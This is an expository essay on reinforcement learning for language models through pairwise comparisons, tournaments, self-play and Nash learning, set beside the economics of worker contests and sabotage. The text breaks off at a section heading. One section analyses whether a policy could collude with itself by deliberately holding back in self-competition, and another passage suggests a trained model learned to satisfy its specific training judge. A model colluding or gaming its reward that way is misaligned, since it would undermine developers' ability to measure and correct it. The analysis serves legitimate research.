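Seeding matters because a random draw puts the two best plans in the same half of an eight-plan knockout 43% of the time, which eliminates at least one of them before the final. With seeding, half as many comparisons gave almost the same result as a full round robin.

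The test had 250 prompts. If each counts as one win or loss, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the results cannot establish which of round robin, seeded elimination and double elimination is best.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used seeded elimination with groups of 16, which raised the win rate to 41.8%. GRPO with separate scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning, and GSPO, a related method, reached 17.2%. Group size made a large difference, as ArenaRL's win rate was only 20.8% with groups of two.

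On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures cover only usable reports, which ArenaRL produced for 99% of prompts and GRPO for 17%. There were 100 test prompts, so GRPO's win rate is based on 17 reports. If failures count as losses, the win rates are about 64% and 4%. ArenaRL's lead was smaller on three writing benchmarks, where it averaged 80.3 points against 73.6 for GRPO.

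The travel and research results do not isolate the effect of comparison, because the methods also gave the judge different information. ArenaRL's judge saw the working, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO saw only final answers. The test judges also assessed the working, which had counted in training only for ArenaRL. In a fairer experiment, both training judges would have seen the working.

Qwen3-Max was also one of the two test judges, alongside Claude 4 Sonnet. This overlap alone doesn't explain the gap, because GRPO and GSPO were trained with the same judge model. The automated verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time.

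### The same judge, used in different ways

*Tournament-GRPO* (May 2026) offers a cleaner test. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight research reports for each prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter model judged them against a list of criteria for that prompt. In the main experiments, every method used the same starting model, judge and training data, but the methods differed in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards.

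In the simplest tournament, the eight reports are randomly paired, and each winner earns a point and advances until one remains. This takes seven judgments, but the random draw can match the best reports too early. The remedy is to repeat the tournament with new draws and add up the points. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each group of four. Each version had one, two, three, four or eight repeats, making ten designs in all.

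The table shows results on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, after one and two passes through the training data. The average in the second-to-last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, a score for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
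| GDPO, a score for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs compared | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Average of ten tournament designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Best tournament design | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Models trained on comparisons improved faster, but after two passes GDPO had caught up with the method that compares all pairs. GDPO normalizes each criterion separately before combining them, so part of the weakness of separate scores may come from how GRPO combines them.

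The best tournament score overstates how well tournaments work, because it is the highest score from ten designs that were each trained once. Results didn't improve steadily with more repeats, though repeats should make the ranking more reliable. After one pass, the paired version scored 42.4, 51.0, 52.3, 46.3 and 47.0 with one, two, three, four and eight repeats. Chance differences between training runs could explain much of this variation. The average of the ten designs is a fairer guide, and it was ahead of the best method with separate scores by 4.4 points after one pass and 1.1 points after two.

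Comparing answers also took longer than scoring them separately. One pass took about 11 hours with separate scores, 68 hours with three repeats of the paired tournament and 89 hours with comparisons of all pairs.

Grading by a different judge gives stronger evidence in favor of comparing answers. This judge assessed models from the first pass, including four tournament designs, all with groups of four, which scored between 38.6 and 43.1. Comparing all pairs scored 35.5, and the best method with separate scores got 33.5. GRPO with a score for each criterion had been the best separate-score method under the training judge, but here it scored 24.2, the lowest of any trained model. It may have learned to satisfy the training judge in particular. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, the gaps were smaller, with 52.5 for the best tournament, 51.7 for all pairs and 50.6 for the best separate-score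 method.

### Better ranking or a better judge?

Comparing answers changes both the judge's task and the resulting rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated these two changes in an experiment on image generation.

Wang and colleagues first trained an image model on scores given to each image separately. The scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, the images became heavily oversaturated after about 160 steps. They attribute these failures to what they call an illusory advantage. Images for the same prompt receive nearly identical scores, and the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores, so tiny differences have a large effect on training.

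Their alternative compares every pair in a group of eight images and rewards each image for its win rate. They also tried a control that used the original separate scores only to pick the winner of each pair.

| Training reward | Score on UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 |
| Separate scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares images | 69.46 |

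Converting the scores into win rates added 0.70 points. Switching to a judge that compares images added another 5.14, though this judge was also a different model. So most of the gain on this test came from switching the judge, and little came from rewarding ranks.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard relative rewards as the main stabilizing factor, because the control also greatly reduced the darkening. They suggest that win rates help by spreading rewards more widely, but their method then divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels any benefit from the wider spread. The control must have helped in some other way, perhaps by limiting the reward for one image with an unusually high score.

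Reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random lowered the result only to 67.92. The arithmetic suggests such a small drop, since an image with a true win rate of w now has an average win rate of 0.1 + 0.8w. The order therefore stays the same on average, and division restores the original scale. The test provides little evidence about answer bias, because a judge that always favors darker images makes errors that all go in one direction.

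The extra time was modest in this case. In a timing test, judging took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Comparison reveals small differences of every kind

The strongest evidence that comparison can recover hidden information comes from Landesberg. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt usually tied. Landesberg then had it judge 7,000 pairs both ways:

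| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of the possible improvement over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference scores favored one. When it compared these answers directly, its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time, so it could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

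Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found by contrast an advantage for scoring answers separately. They rewrote a judge's less preferred answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge then switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately. In another test, with answers of equal quality, the judges gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the same answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

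Both findings could partly reflect how finely the judge distinguishes answers. Suppose two answers deserve 5.0 and 5.2, and the judge rounds to whole numbers. The scores tie, and the better answer gets no credit for being better. Now suppose both deserve 5.0, but the judge's bias toward confident language adds 0.2 to one. The scores tie again, this time correctly. A direct comparison would pick a winner in both cases.

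*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that assess speech, reports that one judge gave louder and quieter versions of a recording the same average score but preferred the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also took answers that broke one or two of three formatting instructions and rewrote them to sound assertive. The judges still identified the answer that followed the instructions about as often as before when they scored each answer separately, but they became much less accurate when they compared answers directly, even though they were prompted to consider only the instructions. The four judges were open-weight models released in 2024, and newer ones may be harder to distract.

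The two studies also define a correct verdict differently. Tripathi and colleagues could check the formatting with a program, whereas Landesberg relied on reference scores that may reflect some of the same preferences as the judge's verdicts.

A false tie wastes a comparison in training because neither answer gains on the other. A verdict that depends on tone instead rewards the favored tone, and the policy can learn to use that tone for every prompt.

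### Inconsistent verdicts and the order of the answers

A judge that compares answers can also give different verdicts on the same pair. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and on one task more than half did. The order of the answers varied, so position may have caused some of the changes. A majority vote required 11 judgments, on average, to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

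Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by choosing closely matched answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most inconsistency are often the least important for finding the right ranking. If so, the inconsistency should do little harm when rewards reflect the margin between answers. But when rewards depend only on rank and are evenly spaced, swapping two neighbors in a group of eight changes each answer's reward by a seventh of the full range, however close the two answers were.

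Position bias affects pairwise comparisons and separate scores differently. One of Yagubyan's judges favored the first answer in 21 of the 29 tasks. This bias helps one answer at the expense of the other, so developers have to run the comparison in both orders to cancel it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges who score answers separately also favor certain places in the list of possible scores, some the first and others the last. But if every answer in the group is scored from the same list, much of this bias acts like leniency and cancels when training subtracts the group's average score.

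Preferences can also be inconsistent across three answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 judges and found that when they preferred A to B and B to C, they did not prefer A to C in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases, respectively. The result of a knockout tournament can then depend on which answers are paired first.

### When is comparison the better measurement?

Suppose answer A is 0.4 points better than answer B, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.7 for the difference between two separate scores but only 0.3 for a direct comparison. If style doesn't affect the judge, separate scores put A first 72% of the time and direct comparison puts A first 91% of the time. Now suppose B sounds more confident, and this biases the judge toward B by 0.1 points when it scores the answers separately and 0.3 points when it compares them. Separate scores then put A first 67% of the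 time, and direct comparison 63%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that comparison works better when it removes more random error than it adds in bias. Comparison is most promising when the answers are too good or too similar for the judge's scale to separate them, and when they differ little in length and tone. Scoring each answer separately is safer when the judge can check specific requirements, or when the answers are about equally good and differ mainly in style.

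Some apparent advantages of comparison don't matter for training. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison helped a judge place papers at the right level on a scale but did not improve their order. Getting the level right doesn't help training that subtracts the group's average, because the subtraction removes the level.

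A round robin of eight answers, with each pair judged in both orders, takes 56 judgments, enough to score each answer separately seven times. If the errors are independent, averaging seven scores cuts the variance of random error to a seventh, so repeated scoring is a fairer benchmark for a round robin than a single score. Landesberg found that when each method had to choose the best of four answers within a fixed token budget, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring answers separately, both with GPT-5 and with a smaller judge.

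Choosing pairs more carefully can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform a Swiss-style method that used fewer than 2,500 and chose pairs whose outcomes were uncertain. The simulated judges made random mistakes but did not favor irrelevant features, so the savings apply only to random error.

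Developers can measure both problems before they start training. They can measure the judge's random error by having it judge the same answers repeatedly. To measure bias, they can rewrite some answers in a longer or more confident style without changing the content, and see how often each method changes its verdict. They would need to repeat the bias test during training, because the policy may learn features that the first rewrites did not include.

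## What changes when a model competes against itself?

Ada and Ben each win half the time because they work equally hard. A policy that competes against itself also wins half the time, however good or bad its answers are.

### Why the win rate is always one half

Suppose one policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge compares them. Two facts determine the win rate:

- Both answers come from the same distribution, so the policy is as likely to write A first and B second as the other way round.
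- The judge's chance of preferring A to B and its chance of preferring B to A add up to 1.

Averaged over the two orders, the chance that the first answer wins is

½ × P(A preferred to B) + ½ × P(B preferred to A) = ½

A model that competes against itself has an overall win rate of one half. Any two different answers are equally likely to be drawn in either order, and one wins whenever the other loses, so each side wins half of these matchups on average. An answer that meets an identical copy also wins half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes this about identical answers and subtracts one half from every reward as a baseline.

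A judge that favors the answer it reads first will tend to pick that answer more than half the time, even when one policy wrote both. If it picks the first answer 56% of the time, the extra 6 points reflect the order of the answers and sampling error, because nothing else distinguishes the two sides. Comparing a policy with itself is therefore a useful test of the judge, but it can't show whether the policy is improving.

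### Why training still moves the policy

Training can make progress because each update treats the opponent's answers as fixed. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of groups of two, the opponent is the old policy, which generated the group's answers. The new policy replaces it only after each update.

For example, suppose a policy can write three answers. The judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. The policy currently writes A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. A's win rate against this policy is

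0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.58 for B and 0.38 for C. The three win rates average exactly 0.5 when weighted by how often the policy writes each answer.

A simple update multiplies each answer's probability by twice its win rate. A and B win more than half the time, so their probabilities rise, while C's falls. The new policy produces A 27.2% of the time, B 34.8% and C 38.0%. It beats the frozen old policy 53.1% of the time. The table shows the results of repeating the update.

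| Updates | Share of A, B and C | Win rate against itself | Against the previous policy | Against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0%, 30.0%, 50.0% | 50% | – | 50.0% |
| 1 | 27.2%, 34.8%, 38.0% | 50% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 58.5%, 36.3%, 5.2% | 50% | 51.6% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 81.8%, 18.0%, 0.1% | 50% | 50.4% | 66.2% |

If developers adjusted both sides of the comparison at once, training would have no direction. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A raises the starting policy's win rate by 0.3 points when it is the challenger. Making the same change to its opponent lowers that win rate by 0.3 points, which cancels the gain.

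The last column shows progress because the starting policy never changes. But a fixed opponent becomes less informative once every model beats it. Munos and colleagues compared several models trained to summarize text, with a large language model as the judge. A model trained with a reward model beat the untrained starting model 99.0% of the time, and one trained on comparisons beat it 98.2% of the time. The model trained on comparisons beat the one trained with a reward model 59.8% of the time.

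### When workers agree to hold back

The one-half identity also holds if Ada and Ben both stop working. In the earlier example, the prizes were 2.77 and −0.77 and each worker's intended effort of 1 cost 0.5, so each expected a payoff of 0.50 when both worked. If both do nothing, each still wins half the time and receives 1.00 on average with no effort cost, while the employer pays out 2 and receives nothing.

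Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants would not collude like this. Such collusion is hard to sustain in a single contest without an enforceable agreement. If Ben does nothing, Ada can raise her expected payoff from 1.00 to 1.42 by working as the employer intended. But if the contest repeats and each can see the other's effort, the threat of going back to competing may keep them both idle. With these numbers, the threat works if a payoff next week is worth at least about half as much to them as the same payoff now.

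Some pay schemes make joint shirking possible without any threat. In *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, Mookherjee (1984) derived the conditions under which a tournament is the best scheme, assuming that the employer only has to make the intended efforts an equilibrium. But the same scheme may have a second equilibrium that the workers prefer.

Suppose the only luck is a common shock, which varies so much that the employer can't tell from one worker's output whether that worker made an effort. Working costs a worker $10 and adds one unit of output. The employer pays each worker $20, except that a worker who produces less than the other gets nothing.

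- If both work, their outputs match and each keeps $10 after the cost of effort. Slacking alone would leave a worker with nothing, so working is an equilibrium.
- If neither works, their outputs also match and each keeps $20. Working alone would leave a worker with $10, so slacking is an equilibrium too.

The employer can remove the second equilibrium by promising $35 to a worker who produces more than the other. If one worker slacks, the other then nets $25 by working, which is better than the $20 from slacking too. The promise costs the employer nothing when both work, because neither produces more than the other.

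This remedy fails if the workers can make a binding agreement. Together they keep $40 if both slack, but only $25 if one works for the larger payment. *Divide and Conquer* describes a 2004 theorem by Ishiguro that no collusion-proof contract can produce efficient effort. It argues that the theorem applies only to simple contracts, and that an employer can prevent collusion by treating workers differently and giving them different information.

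Letting competing workers watch each other has no predictable effect. Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* describes two experiments in which Hannan, Towry and Zhang found that it could lead them either to collude or to compete harder.

### Fruit pickers who slowed down for each other

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found that workers on a British fruit farm did hold back. They studied the farm's personnel records for the 2002 picking season. During the first eight weeks, the farm set the pay per kilogram by dividing a fixed hourly amount by the average number of kilograms everyone in the field picked per hour that day. If everybody picked twice as fast, the rate per kilogram halved and nobody earned more. If only one person picked faster, that person earned more but lowered the rate for everyone else.

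The farm then switched to an ordinary piece rate for eight weeks. Among 142 workers who picked under both schemes, average productivity rose by about 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilograms an hour.

A comparative scheme could lower productivity even if every worker were selfish, so Bandiera and colleagues calculated how hard selfish workers would have picked under it. The actual pickers worked less hard than that, but harder than they would have if they had cared about the whole group's welfare as much as their own. They held back more when they worked beside friends. Under the piece rate, where picking fast hurt nobody, working beside friends made no difference.

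Everyone switched schemes on the same day, so there was no control group, and changes during the season could explain some of the rise. But the pickers held back only when they could see each other, and not when tall plants blocked their view. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that simple kindness could not be the reason, because a kind worker would slow down whether or not anyone was watching.

### Could a policy collude with itself?

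A policy might seem better able to collude with itself than Ada and Ben are with each other, since all its answers come from the same weights. If training penalizes moving away from the reference model, colluding could also reduce that penalty.

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, the judge always prefers A, and the penalty weight β is 0.25. Training settles on a policy that writes A 88% of the time. In the table, holding back means staying at the reference model, and competing means moving to the trained policy. A policy's payoff is its win rate minus its penalty.

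| Own choice and opponent's choice | Ada's payoff | Policy's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both compete | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Competes while the opponent holds back | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| Holds back while the opponent competes | 0.08 | 0.31 |

In both columns, the two sides do better if they both hold back than if they both compete, but each side does better by competing, whatever the other does.

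Ada can compare the first two rows and decide to keep a promise, but an ordinary update makes no such comparison because it takes the opponent's answers as given. An answer gets no extra reward for making it easier for opposing answers to win. In this example, A's win rate is always 0.5 higher than B's, so training shifts the policy from B toward A.

The apparent joint gain also depends on how one writes the payoffs. Munos and colleagues add the opponent's penalty to each side's payoff as a bonus. The two payoffs then always add up to 1, so the sides can't increase their total by holding back together. The updates are the same in either version, because a side's answers don't affect its opponent's penalty.

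To hold back on purpose, a model would need foresight that these updates don't require. It would have to predict how its present answers would affect later versions of itself, care more about that outcome than about the immediate reward, and expect to reason the same way when producing its other answers. Shared weights could make that last expectation more reasonable than Ada's trust in Ben. But self-competition alone doesn't supply the first two requirements, which concern the model's goals and its understanding of training.

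Developers would have to look for any such decline by comparing the policy with fixed answers, because the self-play rewards would not reveal it.

### When one contestant is stronger

If Ada is much better than Ben, both have less reason to work, because she will probably win anyway. The incentive is still the prize spread times g(μ_Ada − μ_Ben), which shrinks as the gap between them grows. If each worker's luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2 cuts this incentive to 37% of its value in an equal contest, and a gap of 4 cuts it to 2%.

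An employer can restore the incentive by increasing the prize spread or by adding a head start, called a handicap, to Ben's output. Suppose the efficient efforts are 2 for Ada, whose costs are lower, and 1 for Ben. Each unit of output again sells for 1, so the prizes must add up to 3.

| Ben's head start | Prize spread needed | Ada's chance of winning | Ada's expected prize | Ben's expected prize |
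|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 76% | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.77 | 64% | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Giving Ben a head start equal to the full gap in ability makes the contest even, but Ada then receives less than the 2 units she produces, so she would rather compete against someone of her own ability. With no head start, Ben receives less than he produces and would also rather compete against someone of his own ability. Lazear and Rosen showed that when the gap is small, a head start of about half the gap leaves both willing to take part. Ada keeps an advantage because she contributes more to the total output.

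Employers can use handicaps only if they know who is stronger. Lazear and Rosen found that when only the workers know their own ability, workers don't sort themselves into suitable contests, because both weak and strong workers expect larger prizes in the strong league. Employers therefore have to use credentials or past results to decide who may enter.

The same problem arises when a language model's opponent is much better or worse than it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement raises the chance of winning in proportion to P × (1 − P), the slope of the logistic curve, where P is the current chance. The last column of the table assumes that eight equally good answers each meet the same opponent and that the verdicts are independent.

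| Gap between scores | Chance that the stronger side wins | Slope | Chance that all eight verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 86% |

At a gap of 4, an improvement changes the win rate about a fourteenth as much as in an even contest. If all eight answers win or all eight lose, they get the same reward, so comparing them gives no reason to favor any of them.

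### Which opponent should a policy face?

Developers only have to write or generate a fixed reference answer once, and they can measure progress against it, but the policy may soon become much better than the reference. ArenaRL's anchor, by contrast, comes from the model being trained. A frozen earlier version of the policy also becomes too weak, but more slowly if developers replace it from time to time. The current policy is always an even match for itself, so its win rate stays around 50% and doesn't measure progress.

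Developers can also mix these opponents. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a setting that runs from 0, where the policy meets itself, to 1, where it meets a fixed reference policy. In between, the opponent's probability of writing an answer is proportional to

(current policy's probability)^(1 − setting) × (reference policy's probability)^setting

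Munos and colleagues trained models against several of these opponents. In one version, the opponent used a moving average of the policy's past weights, so it lagged behind the current policy. The table orders the opponents roughly from most out of date to most current, with the mixture last.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the self-play model |
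|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 21.1% |
| Slower moving average | 96.1% | 36.2% |
| Faster moving average | 97.0% | 44.5% |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Current policy mixed with the starting model, setting 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% |

The model trained to beat the starting model was the worst at beating it. This fits the slope calculation, since a policy that already wins nearly every comparison has little left to learn from that opponent. The advantage of mixing is less certain. With mixing settings of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, the trained models beat the self-play model 50.4%, 54.5% and 49.9% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and caution against treating the results as a contest between methods.

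### Matching opponents by rating

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, adapted a solution from chess. They gave the policy and its opponents Elo ratings, which predict that a player rated 400 points above another will win 91% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. The policy's rating rises when it wins more often than predicted. For each prompt, the system chooses an opponent with probability proportional to

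e^(−rating gap / T)

where a small T concentrates on the closest opponent and a large T makes the choices more even.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, started at a rating of 1,350. Its three opponents were Qwen2.5-14B at 1,400, Qwen2.5-32B at 1,700 and Qwen3-8B at 2,000. With T = 200, the formula initially selects them 79%, 18% and 4% of the time. As the policy's rating rose, the system chose the stronger models more often. A judge model decided each comparison, and an answer earned nothing if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

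The table shows results after 500 training steps. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Opponent during training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
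| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6% | 35.7% | 7.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 31.9% | 7.90 |
| Rating-matched pool | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |
| None, answers scored separately | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |

The smallest opponent improved the AlpacaEval win rate much less than the others did, as the slope would suggest. But the results give only weak support for matching by rating. The pool tied with a fixed 32-billion-parameter opponent on the plain win rate and led it by 2.5 points on the length-controlled win rate. It led separate scoring on these measures by 2.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so sampling error could explain gaps of this size. The pool also did worse than every larger fixed opponent on MT-Bench.

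Zhao and colleagues also trained the policy against a frozen copy of its starting version. The trained policy's AlpacaEval win rate was between 44.5% and 49.2% at the three points they measured, and its final MT-Bench score of 8.05 was higher than any in the table. The same choice of opponent produced the weakest model in Munos and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues used GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. This keeps updates large even when one side wins most comparisons, unless all the verdicts in a group agree.

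Concentrating on the nearest opponent was risky. With T = 20, the policy reached the highest rating, about 2,400, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. By then its only opponent was Qwen3-8B, whose answers Zhao and colleagues had all generated and stored before training. The policy may well have outgrown the pool, whose strongest member was rated 2,000, and been learning to beat those stored answers in ways that didn't help elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues say instead that Qwen3-8B had deteriorated, but its stored answers couldn't change. The MT-Bench decline they cite, from 8.15 to 7.86, was in the policy they trained against Qwen3-8B.

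### When preferences run in a circle

Ratings, like reward-model scores, can't represent preferences that run in a circle, so "stronger opponent" then has no clear meaning. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze three groups of people who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose the groups have these sizes:

- 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C.
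- 35% rank them B, C, A.
- 25% rank them C, A, B.

Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

A reward model has to score one answer highest, and which one depends on the data. If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, B gets the highest score because it wins 55% of its comparisons. If they never compare A with C, A gets the highest score. With a weak penalty, training would then make the policy write that answer almost every time, even though a majority prefers another answer to it.

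Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a preference model that reads two answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Developers then look for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across all possible opponents. Ye, Xiong and colleagues show in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that, without a penalty, this policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If one answer beats all the others, as A did in the first example, the policy always writes that answer.

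In the circle, the policy has to mix its answers. Under Pásztor and colleagues' formula, it writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each answer's share equals the margin of victory between the other two. For example, B beats C by 75% to 25%, so A's share is 50%. Every answer then wins half its comparisons with the mixture, so no opponent can beat the mixture more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture represents a divided population better than a single answer does. The mixture also changes gradually as the population changes. In their example of three almost equal groups, a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches a reward-model policy entirely from one answer to another but barely changes the Nash policy's mixture.

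Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers may be undesirable when people need consistency. They propose training one policy to answer first and a second to improve on that answer. In this example, the first policy would choose A, because A's worst defeat, 60% to 40%, is narrower than B's or C's. The second would reply with C. Someone who dislikes the first answer can therefore get a different one without relying on chance.

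The Nash mixture is harder to find than to define. If each new policy writes whichever answer best beats the previous policy, training that starts from A switches to C, then to B, then back to A. The new policy beats its predecessor 60%, 75% and 65% of the time, but after three rounds there has been no progress. A win rate against a frozen earlier policy is therefore reliable evidence of improvement only when preferences don't form a cycle.

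Smaller steps help, but the policy may still oscillate around the mixture. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image generation, adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy because the greedy update can be unstable. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) cites a proof that the average of all the policies from self-play approximates the equilibrium, even if the last one does not. But using that average means storing every policy, which takes a lot of space for large models.

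Munos and colleagues' solution is to train against the mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium of the game with a penalty, so developers can discard the earlier ones. After T updates, its distance from that equilibrium, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most

8 / (τ² × (T + 1))

where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 updates to guarantee a distance of 0.1, although training may get there sooner. The proof applies to a policy whose probabilities training can set individually, whereas changing a language model's weights for one answer also affects others.

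It is unclear how often circular preferences matter in practice. Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found them in both people and language-model judges. Ye and colleagues suggest that the roughly 70% accuracy of typical Bradley-Terry reward models may be another sign of them, but ordinary disagreement between people would also limit accuracy. Ye's team also trained a reward model and a preference model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The preference model picked the better answer more often on reasoning tasks, 94.8% of the time against 87.8%, and about equally often on chat. Circular preferences are more likely in matters of taste than in mathematics or code, so the preference model's advantage on reasoning probably came from reading the two answers together.

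## Do comparisons invite sabotage?

Ada can win a tournament by producing more than Ben or by making Ben produce less. The models so far allow only the first. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) studies both and concludes that some pay compression is efficient when rewards depend on comparing workers, because it discourages uncooperative behavior.

Sabotage at work can be as simple as withholding information, and it rarely involves breaking machines. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes a press report that some Microsoft employees withheld information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead, at a time when the company ranked employees against their peers. The paper distinguishes sabotage, which damages someone else's result, from cheating, which usually inflates the cheater's own, although the two can overlap.

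### Why the best prize spread is narrower

Suppose Ben can destroy some of Ada's output, and she can destroy some of his. Her output is now

q_Ada = e_Ada − s_Ben + ε_Ada

where e_Ada is her effort, s_Ben is the number of units Ben destroys, and ε_Ada is luck. Effort costs each worker e²/2 and sabotage costs 2s², which includes the trouble of hiding it. Each unit of output sells for 1.

Ada's expected lead over Ben is (e_Ada + s_Ada) − (e_Ben + s_Ben). One unit of sabotage therefore improves her chance of winning exactly as much as one unit of effort. Let R be the prize spread multiplied by g(0), which is the expected prize money she gains from one more unit of lead. She adds effort and sabotage until the marginal cost of each equals R:

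- The marginal cost of effort is e, so e = R.
- The marginal cost of sabotage is 4s, so s = R/4.
- Average output per worker is e − s = 0.75R.
- The two activities together cost each worker R²/2 + 2(R/4)² = 0.625R².

If competition between employers passes the value of the output on to the workers, each worker receives 0.75R − 0.625R² after costs, which is largest when R = 0.6. Without sabotage, the best R was 1. The table gives the prize spread for normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1.

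| R | Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output per worker | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.54 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 2.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 |

A narrower spread reduces effort and sabotage in the same proportion, so sabotage stays at a quarter of effort in every row. The employer accepts less output because the last units of effort are the most expensive, and each now brings some sabotage.

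Even the best tournament leaves each worker with 0.225, while a piece rate still gives each worker 0.50 because Ada gains nothing by harming Ben. The two schemes are therefore no longer equivalent when sabotage is possible, even for workers who don't mind risk. An employer would prefer the tournament only if it saved at least 0.275 per worker on measurement.

The result depends on the cost of sabotage. If that cost is ks²/2 (k = 4 in the example), the best value of R is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.8 when k = 9. When k = 1, destroying a unit costs as much as making one, every unit of extra effort brings a unit of destruction, and the best prize spread is zero. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1991 paper by Drago and Turnbull that recommended giving up tournaments altogether when sabotage is a serious threat.

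Paying workers relative to a peer's output also rewards sabotage. In the earlier example about noise, the best share of Ben's output to subtract from Ada's was 80%. With that share, Ada earns $1 for making a unit and 80 cents for destroying one of Ben's. An employer who expects sabotage should subtract less.

Making a contest more even also increases the incentive to sabotage, which the case for handicaps left out. In a close contest, each unit of lead is more valuable to Ada, whether she gains it through her own work or by sabotaging her rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study of British horse racing by Brown and Chowdhury, who compared standard races with handicap races, in which better horses carry more weight. The weights reduced the favorite's chance of winning, but jockeys in handicap races were more likely to bump other horses or block their path.

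### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

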